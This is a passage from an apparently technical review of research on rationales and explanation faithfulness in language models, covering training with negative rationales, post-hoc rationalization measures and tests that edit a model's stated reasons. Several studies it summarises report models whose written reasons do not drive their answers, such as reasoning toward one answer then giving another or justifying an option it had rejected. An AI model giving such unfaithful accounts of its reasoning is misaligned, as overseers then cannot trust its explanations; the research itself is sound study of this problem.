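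1. The model describes the picture, reasons about the question and picks an option.
2. A program keeps the outputs that picked the correct option and drops the rest.
3. For each question it got right, the model sees the correct answer along with one wrong option, describes the picture again and explains why that option is wrong. It repeats this for every wrong option.
4. The researchers train the original model on both sets of text. In this training they leave the correct answer out of the prompts for negative rationales.
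5. The newly trained model starts again at step 1. Sharma and colleagues ran six or seven rounds.

The ablation used LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, in two subject areas. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training text | Language science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 46.9 | 60.2 |
| Supporting rationales without descriptions | 46.4 | 59.6 |
| Supporting rationales with descriptions | 48.3 | 64.6 |
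| The same, plus negative rationales | 55.9 | 67.2 |

Training on supporting rationales did no better than training on answers alone, much as Shi and colleagues found. Adding negative rationales raised accuracy by 7.6 points in language science and 2.6 points in common sense. The language science scores are consistent with a test set of 211 questions, so the 7.6-point gain would be 16 questions.

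It is unclear whether the content of the arguments produced these gains. A question with four options yields one supporting rationale and three negative ones, so the full method trains on far more text, and Sharma and colleagues did not compare it with training on an equal amount of supporting text. The negative rationales can also reveal the answer. For example, one question shows a lizard and a polar bear and asks which is camouflaged in a sandy desert. The explanation of why the polar bear is wrong begins by naming the lizard as the correct answer. The prompt omits the answer, but the model still learns to write it, so negative rationales like this one also teach the correct answer.

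LLaVA averaged 54.3 percent across the four subject areas with the full method. The main competitor was STaR, a 2022 method that also trains a model on its own rationales. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR shows it the correct answer and has it write a new rationale. Sharma and colleagues report an average of 51.2 for STaR, but its four scores average 52.4, so the lead is about 2 points instead of 3. STaR scored higher on natural science, 53.9 to 50.5. See-Think-Learn had a larger lead with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a stronger model tested in two areas, where it scored 85.4 percent, compared with 81.1 for STaR and 80.8 for training on answers alone.

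The task in step 3 is much easier than the one Balepur and colleagues set, where models had to reject an option without knowing or discussing the right one. It is also broader than arguing against a rival label, because the model rejects every wrong option, including implausible ones. In the printed examples, the trained model answers new questions with only a description and a supporting rationale. If the negative rationales helped, they did so during training, and the model didn't need to write a counter-argument for each new question.

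### Finding the difference that decides

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BIRD*, concentrate on the closest rival. They start from the observation that two similar pictures can differ in many ways that have no effect on the model's choice between their answers. Their method looks for a difference that does affect it. The training data already contains a rationale for each answer, and BIRD improves these rationales as follows:

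1. For each training picture, a program finds the most similar pictures that go with the same kind of question but have a different answer. It measures similarity in the model's own internal representation.
2. Among those other answers, it selects the one that the model considers most probable for the original picture. This is the rival, and the closest picture with that answer becomes the comparison.
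3. The model sees both pictures, with the answers hidden, and proposes three differences. Each difference consists of one observation about each picture.
4. The program adds each observation to the prompt and measures how it changes the model's preference between the two answers.
5. The model rewrites the original rationale to include the best observation about the original picture. At this step it sees the correct answer and the rival.

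If no difference scores well enough in step 4, the original rationale stays unchanged. The researchers then train the model on the rationales in the ordinary way, with one picture per example.

The score in step 4 has two parts, the gain and the transfer. The gain is how much an observation strengthens the right answer over the rival on the picture it describes, averaged over the two pictures. The transfer is how much the same observation pushes the model toward the same answer when the program attaches it to the other picture, where that answer is wrong.

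```
score = gain − 2 × transfer
```

Invented numbers for the two bank labels illustrate this. In a card_arrival message the customer reports a missing card, while in a card_delivery_estimate message the customer asks how long delivery takes. If these observations have a gain of 0.8 and a transfer of 0.1, the score is 0.6, well above the threshold of 0.2. Another difference is that the first customer sounds annoyed and the second does not. Suppose this has a gain of 0.9 but a transfer of 0.5, because the note about annoyance sways the model even when paired with a calm message. The score is then −0.1, and the program discards it. The gain resembles the weight of evidence described earlier, but it measures what sways this particular model, which may differ from what actually distinguishes the labels.

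Liu and colleagues tested the method on charts and medical images with two models, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3-8B. The table gives average scores over six test sets.

| Training rationales | Qwen3.5-9B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.0 | 54.9 |
| Original rationales | 59.7 | 57.8 |
| With a randomly chosen difference | 60.3 | 58.2 |
| With the difference that has the largest gain | 61.1 | 59.0 |
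| With the highest-scoring difference (full method) | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Full method, but with the other model's rationales | 60.3 | 58.2 |

The rows for random, largest-gain and highest-scoring differences give the best evidence in this group of studies that the content of a contrast matters, because all three versions choose from the same proposed differences and change the same number of rationales. Using a random difference raised scores by only about half a point over training on the original rationales, and choosing the difference by its score added another 1.7 points with both models. The choice of rival answer also mattered. Scores fell by about a point when the program used the answer of the most similar picture instead of the wrong answer the model was most likely to choose.

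Rationales made for one model helped the other much less, by about 1.7 points in each direction. This fits the idea that which labels are confusable depends on the model, and casts some doubt on using one fixed list of confusable pairs for every classifier.

These gains are modest, and the tables don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The comparison also lacks a model trained on answers alone, the hardest baseline to beat in Shi and colleagues' experiments. BIRD uses the contrast to choose which evidence goes into the final rationale, but that rationale describes a single picture and need not mention the rival, so it is not quite a discriminative rationale.

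### Including evidence for the other side

Lee and colleagues come closer to testing whether the written reasons should discuss the other label. They compared two kinds of training rationale, using 1,520 of each and the same four small models. One kind contained only reasons for the gold label. The other also included a point on the other side before the verdict, such as a detail that weakens an otherwise persuasive picture.

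Including the opposing evidence did not consistently improve accuracy. The changes were +0.3, −5.5, −1.3 and −0.1 points, or +1.6, −2.3, 0.0 and +0.4 after GPT-5 had corrected factual and logical errors in the rationales. However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the longer rationales. To equalize the total amount of text, Lee and colleagues trained for fewer steps on the rationales with opposing evidence, so those models saw fewer labels. The model that lost 5.5 points was trained for 225 steps instead of 446. If learning the labels matters as much as Shi and colleagues found, this could explain part of the loss.

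The task also has only two labels, persuasive and unpersuasive, and naming an alternative should help least when there are only two. Conceding that a picture has a weakness is different from arguing that the label "unpersuasive" does not fit. The concession adds evidence for "unpersuasive" to the training text but leaves the model to learn why that evidence was outweighed.

### Reasons written with the answer in view

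In every method described here, the gold label helps determine the training text. Hunyuan-turbo received the label before writing, as did the models that wrote negative rationales and the final versions in BIRD. Most of this text is therefore post-hoc justification of a known answer. The trained model learns from these justifications but has to classify new texts without knowing their labels.

Showing the label has a practical benefit. Shi and colleagues had two annotators rate samples of 100 rationales and found that supplying the gold label clearly improved quality, while wrong labels led to repetitive and incoherent text. One of the rated qualities was "faithfulness", but they defined it as accuracy about the text and the label, so a purely post-hoc rationale can get the highest score.

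In an example from Sharma and colleagues, an untrained model answering a question about desert camouflage correctly wrote that the lizard blends into the sand, but then picked the option for the polar bear. STaR's procedure gave the model the letter of the correct option and had it explain again. The model treated that letter as the polar bear option and wrote that polar bears are adapted to sandy deserts. Because this rationale ends in the right letter, it would pass a filter that checks only the answer. See-Think-Learn avoids such cases by dropping the questions that the model got wrong, although its negative rationales still depend on seeing the answer. Human judges preferred its rationales to STaR's, but their preference measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

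A prompt that names a rival label as well as the gold label gives the model more to rationalize. To turn errors into rules, Gupta and colleagues told the model that the text "truly belongs" to its gold label and asked why the wrong label was tempting. This works well if the gold label is right. But if the gold label is doubtful, as with card_arrival for "How long will it take for me to get my card?", the model must invent a distinction to explain why card_delivery_estimate is wrong, and training another model on that explanation would teach it the invented distinction.

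BIRD partly limits the problem because the model proposes differences without seeing the answers. Liu and colleagues also tried adding the chosen observation to the old rationale instead of having the model rewrite the rationale. This lowered the average by less than 0.4 points with each model, so most of the gain did not depend on letting the model see the answer as it wrote. However, they still used the answer to choose the observation.

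An older method, *SCOTT* (2023), makes rationales depend even more strongly on the answer. A large teacher model writes rationales for known answers, and the procedure favors words that are more likely given the right answer than given a wrong one. This made the teacher's rationales more consistent with their answers. A smaller student model trains on these rationales and also on rationales for wrong answers, where it must give the wrong answer that the rationale supports. Students trained this way relied more on their own rationales when choosing an answer, but the method does not make the rationales depend more on the input text.

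### Measuring how far the answer steers the reasons

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much seeing an answer shapes the reasoning a model writes for it. In reverse chain-of-thought generation, a model receives a question and its answer and writes the reasoning that leads from one to the other. The researchers applied three measures to open-ended questions from users of a chatbot comparison site, which had long answers instead of labels.

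Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning, excluding words already in the question and weighting rare words more heavily. It is easy to compute but misses influence that leaves no shared words.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer helps to predict the reasoning as the model writes it:

```
trajectory anchoring = average, over each next word, of
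    uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with the answer
```

Suppose that at one point in the text, a model without access to the answer assigns equal probability to eight possible next words, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. If access to the answer narrows the choice to two equally likely words, or 1 bit, the difference is 2 bits. A high average difference across the text means the answer is influencing the text, even if the text never mentions it.

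Probabilistic anchoring measures how far the finished reasoning gives the answer away:

```
probabilistic anchoring = 1 − surprise at the answer, given question and reasoning
                              / surprise at the answer, given the question alone
```

If the answer's probability rises from 1 in 4 before the reasoning to 1 in 2 after it, the surprise falls from 2 bits to 1, and the score is 0.5. Good reasoning should also make its answer easier to predict, so a high score does not always indicate a fault.

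Peng and colleagues compared four ways of writing the reasoning, using Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 5,000 examples for each. They rescaled the scores against reference texts, which included reasoning written without the answer. The last column gives the percentage of outputs that scored low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Low on both, % |
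|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect question and answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words but increased trajectory anchoring, so the reasoning depended more on the answer even though it looked more independent. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking for it. A model may likewise have to keep track of the answer to avoid it. The measurements are compatible with this explanation but don't test it directly.

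The outline method gives the model an outline to follow instead of the answer. With the answer still visible, the model first writes a list of steps, each with a tag such as "plan", "infer" or "evaluate" and a short description that leaves out results, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". It then writes the full reasoning from this outline. All three kinds of anchoring fell. In a separate check, the reasoning still led to the same kind of answer almost as often as before, so the lower anchoring scores did not come from reasoning that strayed from the question.

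Peng and colleagues also trained models on the resulting text. On ArenaHard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult requests, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on ordinary reasoning written with the answer visible, 52.8 with the threatening instruction and 56.3 with outlines. It scored 59.5 when the training text came from a model trained to write outlines. On a test of long conversations, the threatening instruction lowered the score from 38.2 to 33.0, while outlines raised it to 39.4.

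It is harder to say how much harm comes from seeing the answer. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on a mathematics competition before this training and 33.3 after training on ordinary answer-visible reasoning. With outlines from the specially trained model, it scored 44.2. But the training questions contained little mathematics at that level, so much of the loss may come from the choice of questions. On a smaller set of questions, Peng and colleagues compared ordinary answer-visible reasoning with reasoning that a strong model wrote without seeing the answer. ArenaHard scores were only 1.2 or 2.4 points lower after training on the answer-visible reasoning, depending on which strong model they used. Training with outlines gave higher scores than both, even though the answer was visible.

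These results are evidence against telling the model to write discriminative rationales as if it did not know the label. An outline with steps such as "state what the two labels share" and "find the words that separate them" would be an easy alternative to try. Trajectory anchoring would be the most informative of the three measures. Probabilistic anchoring would be high even when the reasoning is sound, because a rationale that rejects the only serious rival reveals its label.

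### Rationales with and without the label

Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that seeing the gold label has a limited effect on a model's explanations. Their teacher models had seen the label when writing the training rationales. The researchers had the same models judge the pictures again without the label and explain their verdicts. The two sets of explanations were on average 91.6 percent similar in meaning, measured by comparing numerical representations of the texts, but their overlap in wording was about 40 percent.

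The figure is less reassuring than it looks, because two explanations by the same model, about the same picture and supporting the same verdict, would probably be similar anyway. Lee and colleagues give no score for explanations supporting opposite verdicts for comparison. Another measure of similarity in meaning, rescaled so that unrelated texts score near zero, gave 51.4.

The comparison also covers only cases where the teacher reached the gold label by itself, because otherwise the two explanations would be for different labels. Post-hoc rationales are more worrying in the excluded cases, where the teacher must argue for a label it would have rejected. Those cases should be most common among confusable labels, which are the ones researchers want discriminative rationales for. Even when the two explanations are similar, they may not be faithful, since a model may also rationalize a label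 it chose without help.

As a further check, Lee and colleagues edited pictures to weaken the evidence that the teachers' rationales cited. This lowered the teachers' confidence in their verdicts in 74.5 percent of cases, compared with 53.5 percent for irrelevant edits. The rationales therefore tended to cite evidence that affected the teachers' confidence, although this test too used only pictures that the teachers had judged correctly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that neither check rules out post-hoc justification.

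Models trained on these rationales wrote explanations that described the pictures more accurately and matched their verdicts more often than those of untrained models. But weakening the cited evidence lowered the trained models' confidence less often, on average, than it lowered the untrained models' confidence. The trained models' explanations were also little help in spotting mistakes. Depending on the model, 72 to 83 percent of explanations for correct verdicts were both accurate about the picture and consistent with the verdict, compared with 74 to 81 percent for incorrect verdicts.

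## Tests that edit the stated reason

If a model rejects a label for the reason it gives, changing that reason should sometimes change the label it chooses. An experimenter can test this by rewriting the reason and keeping the message the same, or by changing the message so that the reason is no longer true.

Editing the reason tests whether it influences the label, and editing the message tests whether the model responds to what the reason describes. A model can pass either test even if an early preference for one label shaped its argument. Both tests need a control edit, because almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answer.

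### Swapping the two sides of a contrast

An early study of this kind used questions with two options. In one of them, a person with a bag of peanuts and raisins wants something sweeter, and the model must choose which they eat. Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, answered such questions as follows:

1. A program puts both options into a template, such as "Peanuts are __ while raisins are __".
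2. One language model, the explainer, fills the gaps with "salty" and "sweet". It doesn't know which option is correct.
3. Another model, GPT2-XL, reads the question completed with each option, together with the explanation, and measures how probable each version of the text is.
4. The program repeats this with other templates and picks the option with the higher total score.

To make the templates, the researchers had annotators explain the answers to 250 questions and kept the sentence patterns that appeared at least ten times. Without being asked to, people in a pilot contrasted the two options on 76 percent of questions from Winogrande, a set of sentences with an ambiguous reference, and 64 percent from PIQA, a set about practical tasks.

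One model writes the explanation and another, GPT2-XL, reads it and chooses, so the explanation can't be a post-hoc rationale for GPT2-XL's choice. It also isn't GPT2-XL's own reason, so the experiment tests whether a written contrast influences a model that reads it. The table gives accuracy in percent, where chance is about 50. Its contrasts come from T5-11B, the largest explainer.

| What GPT2-XL reads with the question | Winogrande | PIQA | Winogrande, after training | PIQA, after training |
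|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8 | 62.6 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| Clarifying questions and answers | 55.1 | 69.5 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| A contrast | 60.3 | 73.4 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| The same contrast with its sides swapped | 57.6 | 69.5 | 76.1 | 81.0 |

Without training, contrasts raised accuracy by 5.5 points on Winogrande and 10.8 on PIQA. They also beat clarifying questions, an earlier method that does not contrast the options. T5-11B, which wrote the contrasts, had an advantage in that comparison because it is about seven times the size of the model that wrote the clarifying questions. But a T5 explainer half the size of the clarifying-question model still reached 59.2 percent on Winogrande and 72.5 percent on PIQA, so size alone doesn't explain the lead.

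The last row tests the reason itself by swapping the sides of the contrast. "Peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet" becomes "raisins are salty while peanuts are sweet", which supports the wrong option. If GPT2-XL had depended on the direction of the contrast, the swap should have pushed accuracy below the score with no explanation. Without training, accuracy fell by only 2.7 points on Winogrande and 3.9 on PIQA, which left about half of the original gain over that score on Winogrande and nearly two-thirds on PIQA. Perhaps the explanations helped largely by introducing relevant words, such as "sweet", whichever option those words described.

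Other tests gave less support to that reading. After training, accuracy with swapped contrasts was 1.8 points lower than with no explanation on Winogrande, and 0.4 and 1.0 points lower on two smaller sets of ambiguous sentences. So the direction of the contrast mattered, but on most of these tests it mattered less than one would expect if it were the deciding reason.

Swapping the sides also doesn't always reverse the argument. Human judges thought the swap made the other option more likely in 67 percent of the Winogrande explanations they saw and 59 percent of those from PIQA. Paranjape and colleagues had picked these from questions where a contrast had corrected the answer, so the share among all explanations may be lower. The judges also considered only about 40 percent of the original contrasts factually correct. Swapping a false contrast can make it true, which might raise accuracy.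 A cleaner reversal would probably have lowered accuracy more.

In another test, the researchers hid the names of the options. For a question about whether a GPS device or a map was upside down, the explainer received both names and wrote a contrast. The researchers then replaced the names with neutral placeholders in both the question and the contrast before GPT2-XL chose an answer. On Winogrande, the trained system scored 63.2 percent when the names were hidden from both models, 70.4 percent when they were hidden only from GPT2-XL, and 79.1 percent when nothing was hidden. On PIQA, the corresponding scores were 54.6, 64.9 and 83.5 percent.

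The contrasts therefore carried information that GPT2-XL could use. They recovered about 45 percent of the performance lost by hiding the names on Winogrande and 36 percent on PIQA. But hiding the names also prevents GPT2-XL from using what it learned in training about maps and GPS devices, which is the main alternative to using the contrast. A model may rely on an argument when it has little other information but largely ignore the same argument when it can read the whole text, as text classifiers nearly always can.

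### Overwriting a model's own reasons

In newer experiments, the same model writes the reasons and makes the decision. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve open models fill in a checklist or similar form before deciding, much as the template for discriminative rationales requires. They chose tasks in which the completed form determines the decision. In a fact-checking task, for example, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and those answers determine the verdict. They then changed entries in the form and had the model decide again, with the original claim still available to it.

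Before any editing, the models' verdicts matched their own fact-checking forms 70 percent of the time on average. They matched both the original and the edited form only 46 percent of the time. In three of the four tasks, the average gap between these two rates was 18 to 24 points. It was 7 points in the fourth task, which used tables, but there the models' decisions often did not match even the unedited forms.

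More capable models did not always follow the form more closely. When the task was to predict a short program's output, the form was a step-by-step record of the program's variables. The answers of Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, matched its own record 74 percent of the time but matched both the original and the edited record only 16 percent of the time. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger models work out the answer directly from the code. A classifier that can already tell card_arrival from card_delivery_estimate could likewise choose a label without relying on its written argument.

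The models also tended to follow edits that added an error to a correct form more often than edits that fixed an incorrect form. This is a problem for reviewers who hope to correct a label by correcting its rationale.

Part of the gap arose because the decision was hard to work out. When the model only had to pass the form to a program that computed the decision, the gap usually fell below 3 points. But copying a form is much easier, and the program guarantees that the decision follows from the form. No such program exists for most arguments about labels, because no fixed rule turns an argument against a rival label into a final label.

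Training Qwen3-8B to prefer decisions that followed edited forms improved its accuracy on fact-checking but not its faithfulness. Accuracy rose from 63 to 92 percent, and the share of verdicts that matched the model's own unedited forms rose from 72 to 93 percent. But the share of cases in which it followed both the original and the edited form went from 31 to 29 percent. A team that measured only accuracy, or only whether verdicts agreed with the stated reasons, would have reported a large improvement.

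In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) placed an argument for a wrong answer at the start of a reasoning model's output and let the model continue. To pass, the model had to keep its reasoning and answer in agreement, or explain any change of mind, both with and without the inserted argument. The insertion also had to change either its reasoning or its answer. Across twelve open models and 7,186 problems, 49.7 percent of the scorable outputs failed. In a typical failure, the model reasoned toward one answer after the insertion and then gave another without explaining why.

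That figure probably overstates the problem for classification. Under the definition, a model fails if it points out the error in the inserted argument and keeps its original answer, because nothing changed. But this would be the right response for a classifier that has read a bad argument for a rival label. However, these no-change cases caused fewer failures than disagreement between the reasoning and the answer.

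Han and colleagues also measured the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness. After they adjusted for differences between models and tasks, it was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning to ordinary training on examples lowered the pass rate, from 60 to 46 percent in one and from 61 to 51 percent in the other. They attribute this to the fact that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and proper format, but not agreement between the reasoning and the answer.

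### Supplying the missing fact

All these edits change what the model has written. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, instead made the stated reason false and had the model choose again. This is the most direct test so far of a model's reason for rejecting a candidate.

The models answered questions by choosing from several candidates, each with a short profile. After choosing, they named a candidate they had ruled out and said what its profile lacked. Because this reason came after the choice, it could not have influenced it. The test can show whether the missing detail they cited affects the model's choice.

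Llama-3.1-8B received profiles of six films and a question about whose director died later, that of *The Hole* (1960) or that of *Nootrukku Nooru*. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for ruling out another film, *The Hole in the Wall* (1921), was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi took a sentence about a director's death in 2010 from another film's profile, changed the title, and added it to the profile of *The Hole in the Wall*. The sentence was false for that film, but it supplied the information that had been missing from the profile.

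A change of answer after this edit could have other causes. The model might favor any profile that had become longer, or any film whose profile mentioned a death. Rastogi therefore tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football, and also added each sentence to the profile of *The Subterraneans*, a film the model had not mentioned. These were the model's new choices:

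| Added sentence | Added to *The Hole in the Wall* (rejected) | Added to *The Subterraneans* (not mentioned) |
|---|---|---|
| Director's death | *The Hole in the Wall* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Chilean football | *Nootrukku Nooru* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

When Rastogi repeated the question with no edits, the model again chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. The answer changed only when Rastogi added the named fact to the text about the rejected film, and the model then cited the new sentence as its reason. So the stated reason did describe something the model responded to in this case. It was still a bad reason, because acting on it led the model to a wrong answer. The obvious objection to *The Hole in the Wall* is that the question does not ask about that film.

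Rastogi ran the test on three groups of items. The first used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with four options per question. The second used three other models, and the third used the original models with six options. In each cell of the table below, the first number is how many items had the model choose the edited option only after the first edit, and the second is how many had it do so only after the other edit. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for twelve comparisons.

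| Edits compared | First models, four options | Other models, four options | First models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option | 25 v 7* | 10 v 6 | 32 v 15 |
| Named fact or irrelevant sentence, at an unmentioned option | 17 v 6 | 13 v 4 | 22 v 5* |
| Named fact, at the rejected or an unmentioned option | 34 v 18 | 15 v 18 | 51 v 25* |
| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or an unmentioned option | 19 v 9 | 11 v 9 | 36 v 9* |

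The main result, in the first row, is that the named fact alone changed the choice on 25 items and the irrelevant sentence alone on 7. That is an odds ratio of 3.57, with a corrected p-value of 0.021. The effect is small in absolute terms. Of the roughly 380 items compared, the named fact alone changed the choice on 6.6 percent and the irrelevant sentence alone on 1.8 percent, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. On the other 350 or so items, it made no difference which of the two sentences Rastogi added. The stated reason therefore seems to have mattered on roughly one item in twenty.

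The result did not replicate with the other three models, where the count was 10 to 6 on about 310 items. This isn't strong evidence that the effect is absent, because the difference between the two groups of models could also be due to chance. With six options, the original models again switched more often after the named fact, by 32 to 15, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

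If a model's choice really depends on whether a profile states a director's death, that fact should also help an option the model has not mentioned. Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect this effect. The counts in the second row are all in the expected direction, but only the one with six options remained significant after the correction, and it was no longer significant when Rastogi left out Mistral.

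The strongest result is that even an irrelevant sentence has a different effect depending on which option's profile it is added to. With six options, the same irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice on 36 items only when it was in the rejected option's profile, and on 9 only when it was in an unmentioned option's profile. That difference is about 5 percentage points, as large as the main effect. One possible cause is that the rejected option is often the runner-up. Before any edit, the models gave it an average probability of 14 percent, compared with 6 percent for the unmentioned option, so a small disturbance could be enough to change the choice. Rastogi could test this explanation properly only in Llama, and the result was inconclusive. Whatever the cause, an experimenter who edits only the rejected option's profile, with no irrelevant sentence as a control, may credit the argument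 with an effect that any edit there would have had.

In a small pilot with three models and 40 questions each, about 32 percent of the specific rejections included a false complaint that the profile lacked a fact it contained. The other 68 percent were correct. Rastogi calls this figure accuracy, though it measures the complaints and not the answers. The share of false complaints was nearly the same whether the model volunteered a rejection or gave one on request. A false complaint may still be faithful if the model misread the profile and chose on that basis. The main experiment can't show whether this happened, because it used only complaints about facts that were missing.

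The relevant and irrelevant sentences also differed in ways other than relevance. The relevant ones came from profiles for the same question, while nearly all the others came from elsewhere in the dataset and read less naturally where they were inserted. In the third of items where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio at the rejected option fell to 2.00 (p = 0.099, even before correction). The relevant sentences also named another candidate more often, but this worked against the effect, and the main result was stronger, at 19 against 4, when neither sentence did so. An added date could make an option a better answer to a question about who died first, but the main effect was larger on the other questions.

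Rastogi's first program for extracting a model's choice returned the option the model had just rejected in 17.1 percent of the responses where this could be checked. With that error, six of the twelve comparisons would have passed the correction instead of four. Every discriminative rationale names both a chosen label and a rival, so anyone who scores such text automatically runs the same risk.

The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and all came from a few open families. They chose among people and films, not class labels. A class label has no profile to which a missing fact could be added, so the nearest equivalent is to add text to the message. Suppose a model rejects card_delivery_estimate because the bank customer does not ask how long delivery takes. Adding "How long does delivery take?" to the message would make that objection false, while adding "Thanks for your help"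 would serve as a control. But the delivery question could also make card_delivery_estimate the right label. The experiment would then show that the model can classify the new message, but not that its stated reason determined how it classified the original.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested stronger models on decisions about whether to halt a deployment. When a rationale appealed to expected value, meaning benefits and harms weighted by their probability, changing the relevant factors moved the decision in the predicted direction in 59 percent of cases for o3, 73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 74 for GPT-5.5 and 88 for Claude Opus 4.8. The samples were too small to rank the models. These rates are much higher than Rastogi's, but the tasks and edits differ too much for a direct comparison. The factors mentioned in a rationale also did not always affect the decision.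 When the researchers raised a probability, Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the increase in at least 92 percent of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30 percent of cases. Keeping the same decision may be reasonable if the increase was too small to justify a different one.

### When the model writes the edit

An argument against a rival label implies a claim about what separates the two labels. If a model rejects card_delivery_estimate because the customer doesn't ask about timing, it should be able to describe a change to the message that would make that label correct. Several studies have a model rewrite a text to change the label it would assign, and then classify the new text. Researchers call the rewritten text a self-generated counterfactual.

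Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model labeled a text, rewrote it to fit a target label, and then labeled the new version in a fresh prompt. The table gives the lowest and highest results across models. The last column measures the size of successful edits as a percentage of the length of the longer of the two versions.

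| Task | Rewrites that got the target label, % | Size of successful edits, % |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 42–99 | 42–80 |
| Financial tweets, three labels | 65–88 | 34–57 |
| Natural language inference, three labels | 23–91 | 29–45 |
| Yes-or-no decisions about people | 33–90 | 14–61 |

Most models could usually edit a film review or tweet so that their own label changed, but they often rewrote a third of the text or more. An edit that large reveals little about which words had decided the original label. On school arithmetic, the models had to rewrite a problem so that its answer became a particular number, and none succeeded more than 13 percent of the time.

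The fresh prompt is essential, because results changed sharply when Dehghanighobadi and colleagues left the original answer and the rewrite request in the conversation. Mistral-Small's success on the arithmetic problems rose from 0 to 86 percent, presumably because the conversation now contained the number it was supposed to reach. In other cases the extra text lowered success. A DeepSeek model's success on film reviews, for example, fell from 92 to 54 percent. A label that a model gives while its earlier reasoning is still in the conversation is therefore poor evidence of how it would classify the text alone.

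To judge whether an edit is larger than necessary, researchers need to know the smallest edit that would change the model's answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used inputs simple enough to find it. In one task, a model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. There are only 1,920 combinations of age and education, so the researchers could collect the model's answer to each one and, from any starting combination, find the nearest one with a different answer. They did the same for house prices and heart disease, using seven models that included GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

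When the models were free to make any edit, they nearly always changed their own answer, with an average success rate of 97 percent on the income task. But the edits were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks, yet overshot the necessary change by 16 percent of the full possible range on income, 42 percent on house prices and 50 percent on heart disease. When it had to make a house expensive, it proposed the largest house available in 46 percent of cases, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such an edit shows that o3 associates larger houses with higher prices, but it doesn't identify which feature had kept the original house below the price limit.

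When Mayne and colleagues instructed the models to make the smallest edit that would change their answer, success on the income task fell from 97 to 36 percent because most edits were too small to do so. Across all tasks and models, the edits matched the smallest one that worked in only 15 percent of cases, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any task.

The failures don't seem to come from unstable answers or poor arithmetic. In a check with Llama-3.3-70B on the income task, 91 percent of the failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, and o3 made no mistakes when it only had to identify the closest of four cases. In 30 reasoning texts that the researchers read, a DeepSeek model compared the sizes of possible edits correctly but never considered how it would answer the edited question. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from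 21 to 23 percent. This is not very surprising, because training doesn't normally reward a model for learning where its own answers change.

These inputs had two to four features, and a bank message has many more. The smallest useful edit to a message might be one word, such as changing "still" to "yet", and researchers can't check every possible message. But if a model misjudges how much an age must change to alter its answer, its claim that one phrase separates two labels should also be tested. A discriminative rationale may name the right kind of feature but misstate how much it mattered.

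One way to connect such edits to a stated reason is to have the model first list the words that caused its label and then change only those. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tried this in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), using ten models on film reviews and a two-label version of natural language inference. The edits looked like better explanations because they overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they changed the label about as often as edits made without the list. The rates were 59 percent with the list and 58 without it on the reviews, and 67 and 66 percent on inference. The paper concludes that listing the words first made the edits less faithful. Its averages don't show this, though edits by the three largest Qwen models did change the label less often on both tasks. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate on the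 reviews fell from 94 to 83 percent.

Model size mattered much more than the prompt. On film reviews, success averaged 4 percent for the smallest Llama model and 89 percent for the largest. Across the whole experiment, success rose by about 12 points with each doubling in size. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success at changing the answer with a small edit. Larger models are evidently better at rewriting a text until their label changes, which is easier than finding the exact point where it changes.

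Explanations can still help people predict a model's behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), both human participants and model judges predicted a model's answers to altered questions better when they had seen its explanation. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Part of the benefit came from making participants and judges less likely to assume that the model would repeat its original answer, especially when that answer was wrong.

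## Studies of whether the choice comes before the argument

Editing a rationale can show that it affects the label, but not whether the model had chosen the label before writing. Researchers test for this by measuring what the model would answer without reasoning, by reading its internal state, or by adding cues that should not affect the answer. They have nearly always studied ordinary rationales, so their results apply to discriminative ones only by inference.

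### Confident models give fewer reasons against alternatives

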